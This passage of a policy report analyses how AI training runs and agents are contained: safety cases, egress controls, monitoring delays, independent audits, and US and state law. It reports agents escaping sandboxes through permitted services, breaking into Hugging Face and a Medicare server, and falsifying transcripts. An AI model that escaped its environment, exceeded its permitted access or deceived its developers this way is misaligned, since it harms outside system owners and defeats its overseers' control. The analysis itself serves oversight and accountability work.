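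In a safety case, a developer argues that a run is safe by breaking that claim into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. On a checklist, an engineer might just tick "egress control on" and "monitoring on", but in a safety case the developer also has to explain why those two facts together make the run safe. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for instance by showing that the egress rule does not cover one of the machines.

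OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

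The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the proposed guidelines, many of which respond directly to the failures of the summer. Developers should:

- remove faulty tasks from training data, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their environment instead of rewarding them;
- attack their own sandboxes with recent versions of the model in training, and test every service that it can use, including stored copies of the web;
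- keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can later alter;
- set up live monitoring that can alert a person and pause a run automatically.

Another guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning. If a grader marked down reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. Monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

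The guidelines cover only RL training, so they would apply to the run that reached a chatbot in September, but not to an agent that a customer is using or one that OpenAI's own staff use for programming.

### "This training run cannot reach outside systems"

A developer that wants to make this claim about, say, a six-week reinforcement learning run first has to define "outside" and "reach." "Outside" could mean every system that isn't on a written list of 40 machines and services. "Reach" could mean exchanging any data, even through a permitted service, which would include relaying a question to a chatbot. The claim also holds only for the network settings the developer checked.

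The developer could then divide the claim into four parts:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No machine has an open route out | Two separate layers that block all addresses not on the list; a test connection from every machine before the run | Somebody changes a setting after the test |
| No permitted service passes traffic on | A complete list of services, with an attack on each by a recent version of the model | A service is missing from the list |
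| Agents cannot break out of their sandboxes | Results of attacks on the virtual machines and the network around them | An unknown software flaw |
| The model has not outgrown these tests | New attacks every few days, using the latest version | A jump in skill between tests |

The second row deserves the most effort. OpenAI's agents got online through a server that supplied software packages in the spring and summer, and through a service that looks up internet names in September. Both had a legitimate purpose inside the closed environment. A developer that checked only for open connections could have passed the first row both times.

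Two layers of blocking make a strong safety case if they fail independently. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of containing an error that lets traffic out, both will fail in about 1 run in 10,000. But if the same engineer sets up both layers from the same list of addresses, one error in the list can open both, and the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 100. The safety case should therefore include who configured each layer and from what information. OpenAI says that after the September incident it added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the agent.

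Attacks by AI agents provide only limited support for the third row. If 300 independent attempts to escape all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, and the real run may contain many more than 300 attempts. "Cannot" is therefore too strong, but the developer could honestly claim that it knows of no route out and that a specified amount of skilled effort failed to find one.

Monitoring supports the claim that staff would notice and stop an agent before it did much harm. It can't show that agents are unable to reach outside systems, so it does not belong in the table. OpenAI says its safety case for the September run assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was true. The case apparently lacked good evidence that a person or an automated system would act on the alert promptly.

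A drill can test that step. In September, the alert took up to 15 minutes and the reviewer took another three. If staff then use the full 30 minutes that the rule allows, about 48 minutes pass before they order a stop. OpenAI says that its Control Room system, which it introduced in November, can prevent further output from a research run within 35 seconds of that order, so almost all of the delay is in noticing the problem and deciding to stop.

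Whether 48 minutes is fast enough depends on the attack. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That would have left staff more than a day to prevent the breach at Hugging Face. But some later steps in that attack took less than half an hour. Only an automatic stop would be reliable at that speed, and the automatic stop failed in September.

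### OpenAI's controls by December 2026

By mid-November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access, a change from June, when agents in training could visit live government websites. It was also using safety cases in its own development. It says that requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training slows its releases.

The risk increases again once a model leaves training. OpenAI's staff can give models used internally access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, and the company then relies more on alignment and live monitoring. Because a model at that stage can reach outside systems, a safety case would have to show that it uses its access only as intended, which is much harder to prove than a lack of access.

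OpenAI has also clarified its intentions, which may help outsiders interpret the word "unintended" in the Accord. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the *Model Spec* of 29 October makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI's models do not yet fully match it, as was also the case with the 2025 edition.

The written policy has been slower to change. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring the new safeguards together, but its list of safety publications up to 9 November includes no new version. The policy therefore doesn't provide for much of what the company now does to contain its models, and the company could drop those practices without amending it.

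### Do the pauses show that self-enforcement works?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, thinks the company's past actions show at least that it means what it says. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, "as we have done before". The record partly supports him. OpenAI abandoned one model in training, withheld another and accepted a permanent increase in its computing costs. Before the summer's larger failures came to light, it had also paused a long-running model that misbehaved during limited internal use, restoring access only after building new tests and strengthening the safeguards.

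A company can also act faster than any regulator. Its engineers know which runs share a weakness and can stop them the same day. An agency that had to investigate first would probably have needed more than 11 days just to understand the September incident.

The timing of the August pause is the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI had two months of warnings but stopped only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It does seem to have learned, because it intervened at an earlier stage of harm with the September pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But it learned only after harming another company, and it made the later decisions while investigators, journalists and its own customers were watching closely. Those decisions are weak evidence of what it would do with less scrutiny and a rival a few weeks ahead.

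The company's discretion is the more lasting problem. OpenAI chose what to stop, set the conditions for resuming, decided that it had met them and told the public three weeks later. None of this suggests bad faith, and OpenAI published more about its failures than it had to. But if it had restarted after three days with half the repairs done, outsiders would probably have read much the same announcement. Lehane himself writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and argues for mandatory national requirements instead.

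Companies could give up some of this discretion without waiting for a law. A developer could publish a rule that any confirmed outside connection from a closed training run will stop all runs on the same network, and that they will restart only after someone outside the company has tested the repair. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so evaluators may soon be available to do this testing. In September, OpenAI would have met the requirement to stop runs, though hours late. It would not have met the testing requirement for the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found, because it reported them patched before either organisation had checked.

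## Independent audits: the Accord's third layer and the laws of Illinois and California

Under the Accord's third layer, outsiders could test such repairs. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted by The Western Journal. An evaluator usually tests how a model behaves, while an auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work. A company may choose either, but the two produce different evidence about whether its models stay out of other people's systems.

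### What an outsider can check

A test of a model's behaviour, such as AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra, measures the rate of violations. It doesn't show whether the developer's firewall was switched on last March, which an auditor would check in the developer's rules, settings and logs. A good audit could establish that no training machine had an open route to the internet between January and June, but not what the model would have done with one.

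The auditor also has to assess a control's design and operation separately. A well-designed control would achieve its aim if everybody followed it, but some people may not. Accountants make this distinction in SOC 2 reports, which software companies commission to reassure customers about security. A Type 1 report covers design on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period, usually several months.

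| Question | Main evidence | A failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model stay within scope when it could leave? | Repeated test runs | GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software in AISI's simulation |
| Would the control work if everybody followed it? | The written rule, the network plan and attempts to get round them | OpenAI's closed environment contained a software server that agents used to get online |
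| Did the control work throughout the period? | The history of settings, logs and records of alerts | An automatic stop failed to halt OpenAI's training run on 20 September |

The Accord's phrase "operating as intended" fits the last question best. A narrow reading would let a company pass with a weak control, as long as the control worked as the company intended. The Accord does not prohibit auditors from assessing the control's design as well, and a company that wanted a meaningful result would ask them to.

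An auditor also needs something to measure against, so each company has to turn the Accord's vague pledge into specific rules first.

### Auditing one list of addresses

A fictional developer, Halvik, trains agents in a closed environment and hires an auditor to check one control, the list of outside addresses the environment is allowed to contact. The audit covers 1 January to 30 June 2027, and the auditor arrives in July.

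The auditor starts with the criterion, the rule they will compare the facts against. Halvik's rule is that its training machines may contact only addresses on an approved list, and that the firewall blocks all others. To add an address, an engineer needs a written reason, approval from the security team and an expiry date.

The auditor examines the design before looking at what happened. One approved address belongs to a server that supplies software packages. Halvik's rule limits which addresses the machines can contact but not what the servers at those addresses pass on. The auditor sends the server a request for a public website, and the server fetches it. An agent could have done the same on any day of the period, even if every engineer had followed the rule.

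The auditor tests how the control operated using the firewall's own record of changes, which shows 240 additions to the list in six months. The auditor uses this record instead of the file of approvals that the security team offers, because an addition that nobody approved would be missing from that file. To check that the firewall's record is complete, the auditor applies every recorded change to the list as it stood on 1 January and finds that the result matches the actual list on 30 June.

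The auditor could now draw a random sample of 60 of the 240 additions and look for an approval for each. If 12 of the 240 had no approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If only one had no approval, the sample would miss it 75% of the time, and a single lapse can be enough to let an agent out. Since both sets of records are digital, a short program can compare all 240 additions with the approvals. The auditor then uses the sample of 60 to judge whether the written reasons were any good, which the program can't do.

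The comparison shows one exception, a case in which the facts don't match the criterion. On the night of 3 March, an engineer added a public file-sharing site to the list without asking anyone, to rescue a failing training run, and removed it on 12 March. An inspector who checked the list on one random day in the period would have had about a 5% chance of seeing it. The auditor then asks whether any agent used the site, but nobody can tell because Halvik deletes its traffic logs after 60 days.

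In the finding, the auditor describes the rule, what happened, the cause and the possible consequence. One training environment could reach an unapproved public site for nine days because engineers could edit the firewall without going through the approval system. The control failed in both design and operation, although 239 of Halvik's 240 additions had approval. The auditor recommends that the firewall reject any change without an approval number, that Halvik keep its logs for at least a year, and that the package server supply only stored copies.

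The audit is inconclusive under the strict reading of the Accord's access clause, because there is no record of an agent entering anyone's system. Under the looser reading, the finding is directly relevant, and Halvik would struggle to call this control robust.

### The Accord's loophole and OpenAI's four assessors

The Accord would not require Halvik to commission an audit like this one. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that, without rules on auditors' qualifications and independence, two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. The article's headline calls this a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, and the accreditation and minimum qualifications she favours would probably help it against less established competitors.

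Her argument is still sound. She imagines an evaluator that helped design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers may take that report as approval of the whole system. At Halvik, an auditor who agreed to check only whether each addition had approval would not have tested the package server.

The signatories have until 31 December to hire an auditor, but the White House has made the auditor's job even less clear by saying, in a statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), that the auditor is "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitored the models daily would become one of the company's controls, and someone else would have to check whether that control worked.

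OpenAI has named four organisations for the first stage of its outside assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presents the work as support for its commitments under the Accord. The assignments are:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
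- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI carries out after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, to help debug and align them.

Depending on the assignment, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). They can also question the engineers responsible. This access may reveal failures that OpenAI hasn't thought of. But most of the work is evaluating models and tests. METR's study of monitoring comes closest to an audit of a control, and none of the announced assignments checks which outside addresses OpenAI's machines could reach over a given period.

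Goodfire's role also shows why companies need to keep advice separate from auditing. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it finds. Such help can make a model safer, but an organisation that helped repair a model is poorly placed to judge whether the repair was adequate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. ITPro reports that OpenAI plans further "embedded engagements" in the longer term.

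An embedded evaluator can notice problems while there is still time to act. At Halvik, the auditor found the file-sharing site four months late. Someone with daily access to the firewall could have seen it on the morning of 4 March and checked the traffic logs before Halvik deleted them. An embedded evaluator can also ask about things that no written rule covers, such as a message board that agents have set up for themselves.

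Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them, and they depend on the company for access to its systems and staff. METR's summer investigation at OpenAI, for example, covered a period that OpenAI had chosen. A contract could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access for a fixed term and letting evaluators publish any serious finding that the company hasn't dealt with within, say, 60 days.

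An embedded evaluator and an annual auditor would work well together. The evaluator sees events as they happen, and the auditor, who doesn't work alongside the company's staff, can check whether the company acted on the evaluator's reports.

### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 7 July 2026, almost three months before the Accord. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law borrows much from earlier ones in California and New York. SB 315 also requires an outside audit, which the earlier laws do not.

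Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total because the two companies are affiliates. Nvidia has more than enough revenue, but the requirement applies to it only if it trains a model with that much computation.

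From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the part of the Act that deals with frontier AI frameworks. A framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the risk from models in internal use that get round human oversight. The developer must publish its framework and follow it.

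A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare break-in resemble the last two kinds, but both caused far less harm than the definition requires.

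The audit could still cover the controls that would have prevented them. A firewall that keeps an agent from causing a billion dollars of damage also keeps it from reading a statistics website's source code. If Halvik described its address list in its framework, the auditor would have to check whether Halvik kept to the list. If Halvik promised only "appropriate network controls", the auditor would have much less to test. The Act thus gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because it also penalises them for breaking their own frameworks.

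The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to apply them;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

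Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Halvik could reasonably hide the address of its package server until it had repaired the server. A court might have to decide whether Halvik could also hide the fact that agents could get out through the server. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may make the same redactions, though another clause provides for the possibility that the state may hold unredacted copies.

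The Act does not require a developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations or suspend a model after a bad finding. But a finding that the developer broke its own framework gives the attorney general evidence for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so the owner of a hacked server cannot.

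Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. It covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts in July. If the law had been in force then, OpenAI could have disputed whether the falsification showed such a risk.

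Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if that federal document requires equivalent incident reports and outside audits. The current Accord would not qualify because it has no reporting requirement.

### California: a register of auditors and a voluntary scheme

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering.

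An audit is covered if it assesses controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The Accord is not a state law, so this could exclude an audit that a company commissions solely to satisfy it. But California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Halvik's address list were part of its framework, Halvik's auditor would probably have to register.

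The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and may not audit a control that it materially helped to design or run. It also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the audited company in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit can't negotiate for a job with the audited company, but they can accept one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months, which was a better rule because auditors who hope to join a developer soon may go easy on it.

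AB 1405 also requires auditors to list in their reports any matters within the scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The report on Halvik would have to disclose the missing traffic logs. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it.

The sanctions in AB 1405 apply to auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. A developer faces no penalty under this law for a bad audit result. Registration is weak evidence of skill, because an auditor registers by supplying information and paying a fee. The state must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

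The companion law covers auditors' competence in more detail. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must state their qualifications, metrics and methods. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and have procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or loses its independence. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law does not require any developer to use it.

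Legislators gradually weakened the legal protection that SB 813 offered developers for taking part. An early draft would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later one would have made courts presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit carried out to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A carelessly issued certificate therefore can't defeat a victim's claim by itself, but developers also have less reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

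| | Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Six companies, by their own promise | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| What the outsider assesses | Whether controls operate as intended | Compliance with the framework and related duties | Controls needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system or model |
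| Who receives the results | A committee of the company's board | The public and the state, with redactions | The audited company | The law has no rule on publishing them |
| What follows a bad finding | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem | A possible fine if the developer broke the rules | The auditor suggests remedies where appropriate | A court may take the audit into account |

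No arrangement in the table combines a compulsory audit, detailed rules on independence and a duty to fix what the auditor finds. A legislature could combine all three by adopting Illinois's yearly audit and publication, California's ban on auditing one's own work, and the Accord's board committee with a deadline for fixes.

### Payment, standards, skills and secrecy

The most common objection to these audits is that the audited company pays for them, but its power to choose the auditor is more troubling. Both states allow the company to pay, though Illinois and SB 813 prohibit fees that depend on the result. Public companies pay their financial auditors too, and few people conclude that those audits are worthless. But an auditor deciding how to word a finding knows that a developer unhappy with the report can hire someone else the next year. Illinois doesn't require the developer to explain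 the change.

The government could do the testing instead, but a public body isn't automatically independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, an independent division of the department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A testing body under political direction could have reasons to soften its findings, especially about a company the administration favours, or to make them harsher for a company it dislikes.

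A better remedy would be to have developers pay for audits but not choose their auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering its law. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign auditors from an approved list for three years at a time, so that no developer could dismiss one for an unwelcome report. The Accord's signatories could set up a similar arrangement through a shared fund, without waiting for a law.

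Another complaint is that there is no agreed standard. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist. Halvik's audit shows that the complaint is only partly right. Established methods for gathering evidence and testing records worked well on its firewall, but the auditor had no agreed standard for how strict the rule itself should be. A competitor with a looser rule could therefore have received a cleaner report.

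Standards are starting to appear. Desai describes a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a standards company. It combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate based on technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Combining control audits with behaviour tests is sensible, though quarterly tests may still miss several versions of a model that changes every few days during training. Until there is a common standard, auditors should publish the criterion they used alongside the result, so that readers can judge how hard the test was.

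There may also be too few people able to do the audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump told journalists it was very hard for somebody to get into such complex models. The same few organisations are also chosen repeatedly. METR is assessing OpenAI's largest training run and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI has chosen it to review the test that went wrong in July. If METR were short of staff or made a mistake, that would weaken several companies' assurances at once.

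The shortage is less serious for controls than for model behaviour. Thousands of security professionals can audit a firewall and need only some training in how agents exploit permitted services, but far fewer people can design a test that an advanced model doesn't recognise as a test. Developers could therefore hire ordinary security auditors to check controls and leave the specialists free to test model behaviour. When Illinois legislators passed the law, MultiState calculated in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the field had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. A little over a year remains, which may be enough for control audits but looks tight for audits of model behaviour.

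Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve. A useful audit needs the network plan, the firewall's history and sometimes the model's written reasoning, and a leak of any of them could help an attacker or a competitor. Illinois law gives the auditor a right to everything reasonably necessary, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents.

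Such restrictions can make a finding impossible to defend. If Halvik denied that the file-sharing site had ever been on its list, an auditor without notes or copies could rely only on memory. California's AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. An auditor working under both laws could have trouble obeying California's while respecting the limits that Illinois allows a developer to set. One solution would be a sealed archive on the developer's premises that the developer could not alter and the auditor could reopen. Halvik's network plan would then stay in the building, and the firewall record from March would be available if anyone disputed the finding.

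## What the law can do: US regulators and courts, and the EU AI Act

Courts and regulators can punish a developer or order compensation for the owner of a server that its agent entered. An auditor can record that the agent was able to get out of its intended environment, but has neither of those powers. The laws that courts and regulators use are mostly older than AI agents. Hacking laws require proof of what somebody intended. Under consumer-protection laws, proof that a company misled the public can be enough, and much of the official action in the United States in 2026 has relied on those laws.

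### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The Act protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad whose use affects American commerce, so it may protect the Medicare statistics server.

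The Supreme Court narrowed the offence in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It treated access as either permitted or not, so a person who may open a file doesn't break this law by opening it for a bad reason. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can make access unauthorised, or whether a written ban can too.

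On this reading, some unintended access isn't hacking. Ana's travel agent had a working token for her mailbox, so the email she had forbidden went through an open gate. The agents that used stolen logins at Hugging Face, or made the Medicare server run commands, went through closed gates. The crime map in New South Wales is harder to classify because the public tool gave browsers the credential. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other states, concluded that collecting data from public pages probably isn't access without authorisation.

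Even where access was clearly unauthorized, a prosecutor has to prove that somebody accessed the system intentionally. This is easy when a customer tells an agent to break into a rival's server, but much harder when the agent strayed. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice programs, and its prompts told them to use only the specified flaw. A human security tester who mistypes an address and attacks a stranger's server probably lacks the necessary intent, and a company whose agent chooses the wrong server is in a similar position.

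A prosecutor might point to the agents' written reasoning, in which at least one agent recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope. Courts do attribute employees' intentions to their company, but it would be a large step to treat software the same way. What OpenAI's staff knew is better evidence. Two groups had seen the agents' message board by the end of June, and the tests continued. That could support an accusation of recklessness, but the CFAA punishes recklessness only in causing damage, and only when the access itself was intentional.

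An investigation in Arizona may show how far state criminal law can go. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that Attorney General Kris Mayes announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies on 18 November, over signs that agents had entered banks' networks. Her office has not named the banks and is collecting access logs before deciding whether to bring charges.

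The owner of a system can also sue under the CFAA if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum. Hugging Face's staff time alone would probably meet the threshold. But the owner has to prove intentional access, just as a prosecutor does, and the Act bars claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software. That would probably rule out a claim that a developer had built an insecure sandbox or trained a model badly.

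Ordinary negligence law suits these cases better because it doesn't require intent. The owner would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and didn't take reasonable precautions. OpenAI's missed warnings would be strong evidence that it didn't take such precautions. The duty of care is less certain because US courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties had no prior relationship.

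### Amazon v. Perplexity: who is accessing the website?

When an agent visits a website for a customer, a court also has to decide who is accessing the site. Amazon v. Perplexity is the first appellate decision on this question. Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the customer's computer. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet's agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

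Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Amazon also complained that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent; if it had, Amazon could have blocked it. In March 2026 the district court sided with Amazon. As Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains, the judge relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

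The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August without deciding whether consent was enough. It held that, on the evidence so far, the customer and not Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes them calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the judges applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that a wider reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution.

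The case has gone back to the district court, and Amazon can still pursue other claims, such as breach of contract. Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

The ruling protects developers less than it may appear to. Many agents run on their developer's servers and connect to websites from there, so the developer's contact with the owner's system is much more direct than Perplexity's was. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and no customer was using them. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for who "accessed" the servers. OpenAI could still argue that it did not do so intentionally.

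The decision may leave Ana's airline with no hacking claim against the developer if her agent works through her own browser, as Comet does. The airline would then have to enforce its terms against Ana, who is its customer. It could close her account, but it would probably rather stop one developer than pursue thousands of passengers.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act and broken promises

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, which avoids the main difficulty with the CFAA. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid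 and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

The Accord is voluntary, but it could still have legal effect. A company that tells customers it follows the Accord is making a claim about its products, and the FTC can act if that claim is misleading, even though it can't enforce the Accord itself. The agency has long treated broken privacy promises this way.

Suppose Halvik, the fictional developer with the carelessly edited firewall, tells customers on its website that its training machines can contact only approved addresses, but for nine days in March they could also contact a public file-sharing site. Because the claim is about what the machines can contact, the FTC could compare it with the firewall's history and wouldn't need to show that an agent had used the opening. It would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers, such as a bank choosing between Halvik and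 a competitor.

If Halvik had promised only "robust internal controls", as the Accord does, the FTC would have to argue about what customers understand by "robust". Halvik could reply that 239 of its 240 additions to the list had approval. The minimum standards due by 31 January could make such cases easier to bring if the companies publish them, because each standard would be a specific, checkable claim. For the same reason, a company's lawyers may advise it to keep the standards vague or unpublished.

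Vague wording would also make it harder for the FTC to write an order. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order that repeated the Accord's phrase might fail for the same reason, while one that required the company to block outside addresses by default and test the emergency stop every month would be much easier to defend.

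The FTC can apply the unfairness rule even if a company made no promise. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. But the rule concerns substantial harm to consumers, and the known victims of unintended access by AI agents are mostly companies and government agencies. At Hugging Face, for instance, the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets. The FTC would therefore have to rely mainly on harm that was likely but did not happen.

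### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the Accord, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns both unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers.

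CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency then sent both companies civil investigative demands (compulsory requests for evidence) on 14 October. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what their agents did.

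On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. By 4 November the agency had announced no case against Anthropic or OpenAI. Infobae also lists METR among the organisations the investigation covers. METR's records are some of the best evidence about these incidents. If such work draws outside investigators into enforcement cases, they may become warier of doing it, and companies may become warier of giving them access.

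The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if they tell agents to hack in a test and the agents harm a real company. He also said that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That fairly describes the name-clash test, in which the prompt told Claude Opus 4.7 to break in and set no clear scope, but not the Medicare case, in which the instruction was to look up a statistic. Liability based on an instruction to hack would not cover cases like the second, though a deception claim could if the developer had made public claims about containment.

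Even if the FTC wins, the immediate penalty may be small. FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, according to ABC News, but in an ordinary Section 5 case the agency can usually seek them only after a company violates an earlier order. The FTC therefore tends to begin with an order, often lasting 20 years, and can later seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Unlike the Accord, a detailed order would set precise duties and expose the company to a financial penalty each time it violated them.

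Investors may also be able to hold a developer to its promise. Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public, and its filing lists significant costs and changes to its models as possible results of the FTC's investigation, according to Infobae. Under US securities law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue the company over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. If a developer repeated its promise about access in those documents and the promise was materially false, these buyers could sue over it, even though the owner of a hacked server could not.

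### Senator Hawley's inquiry

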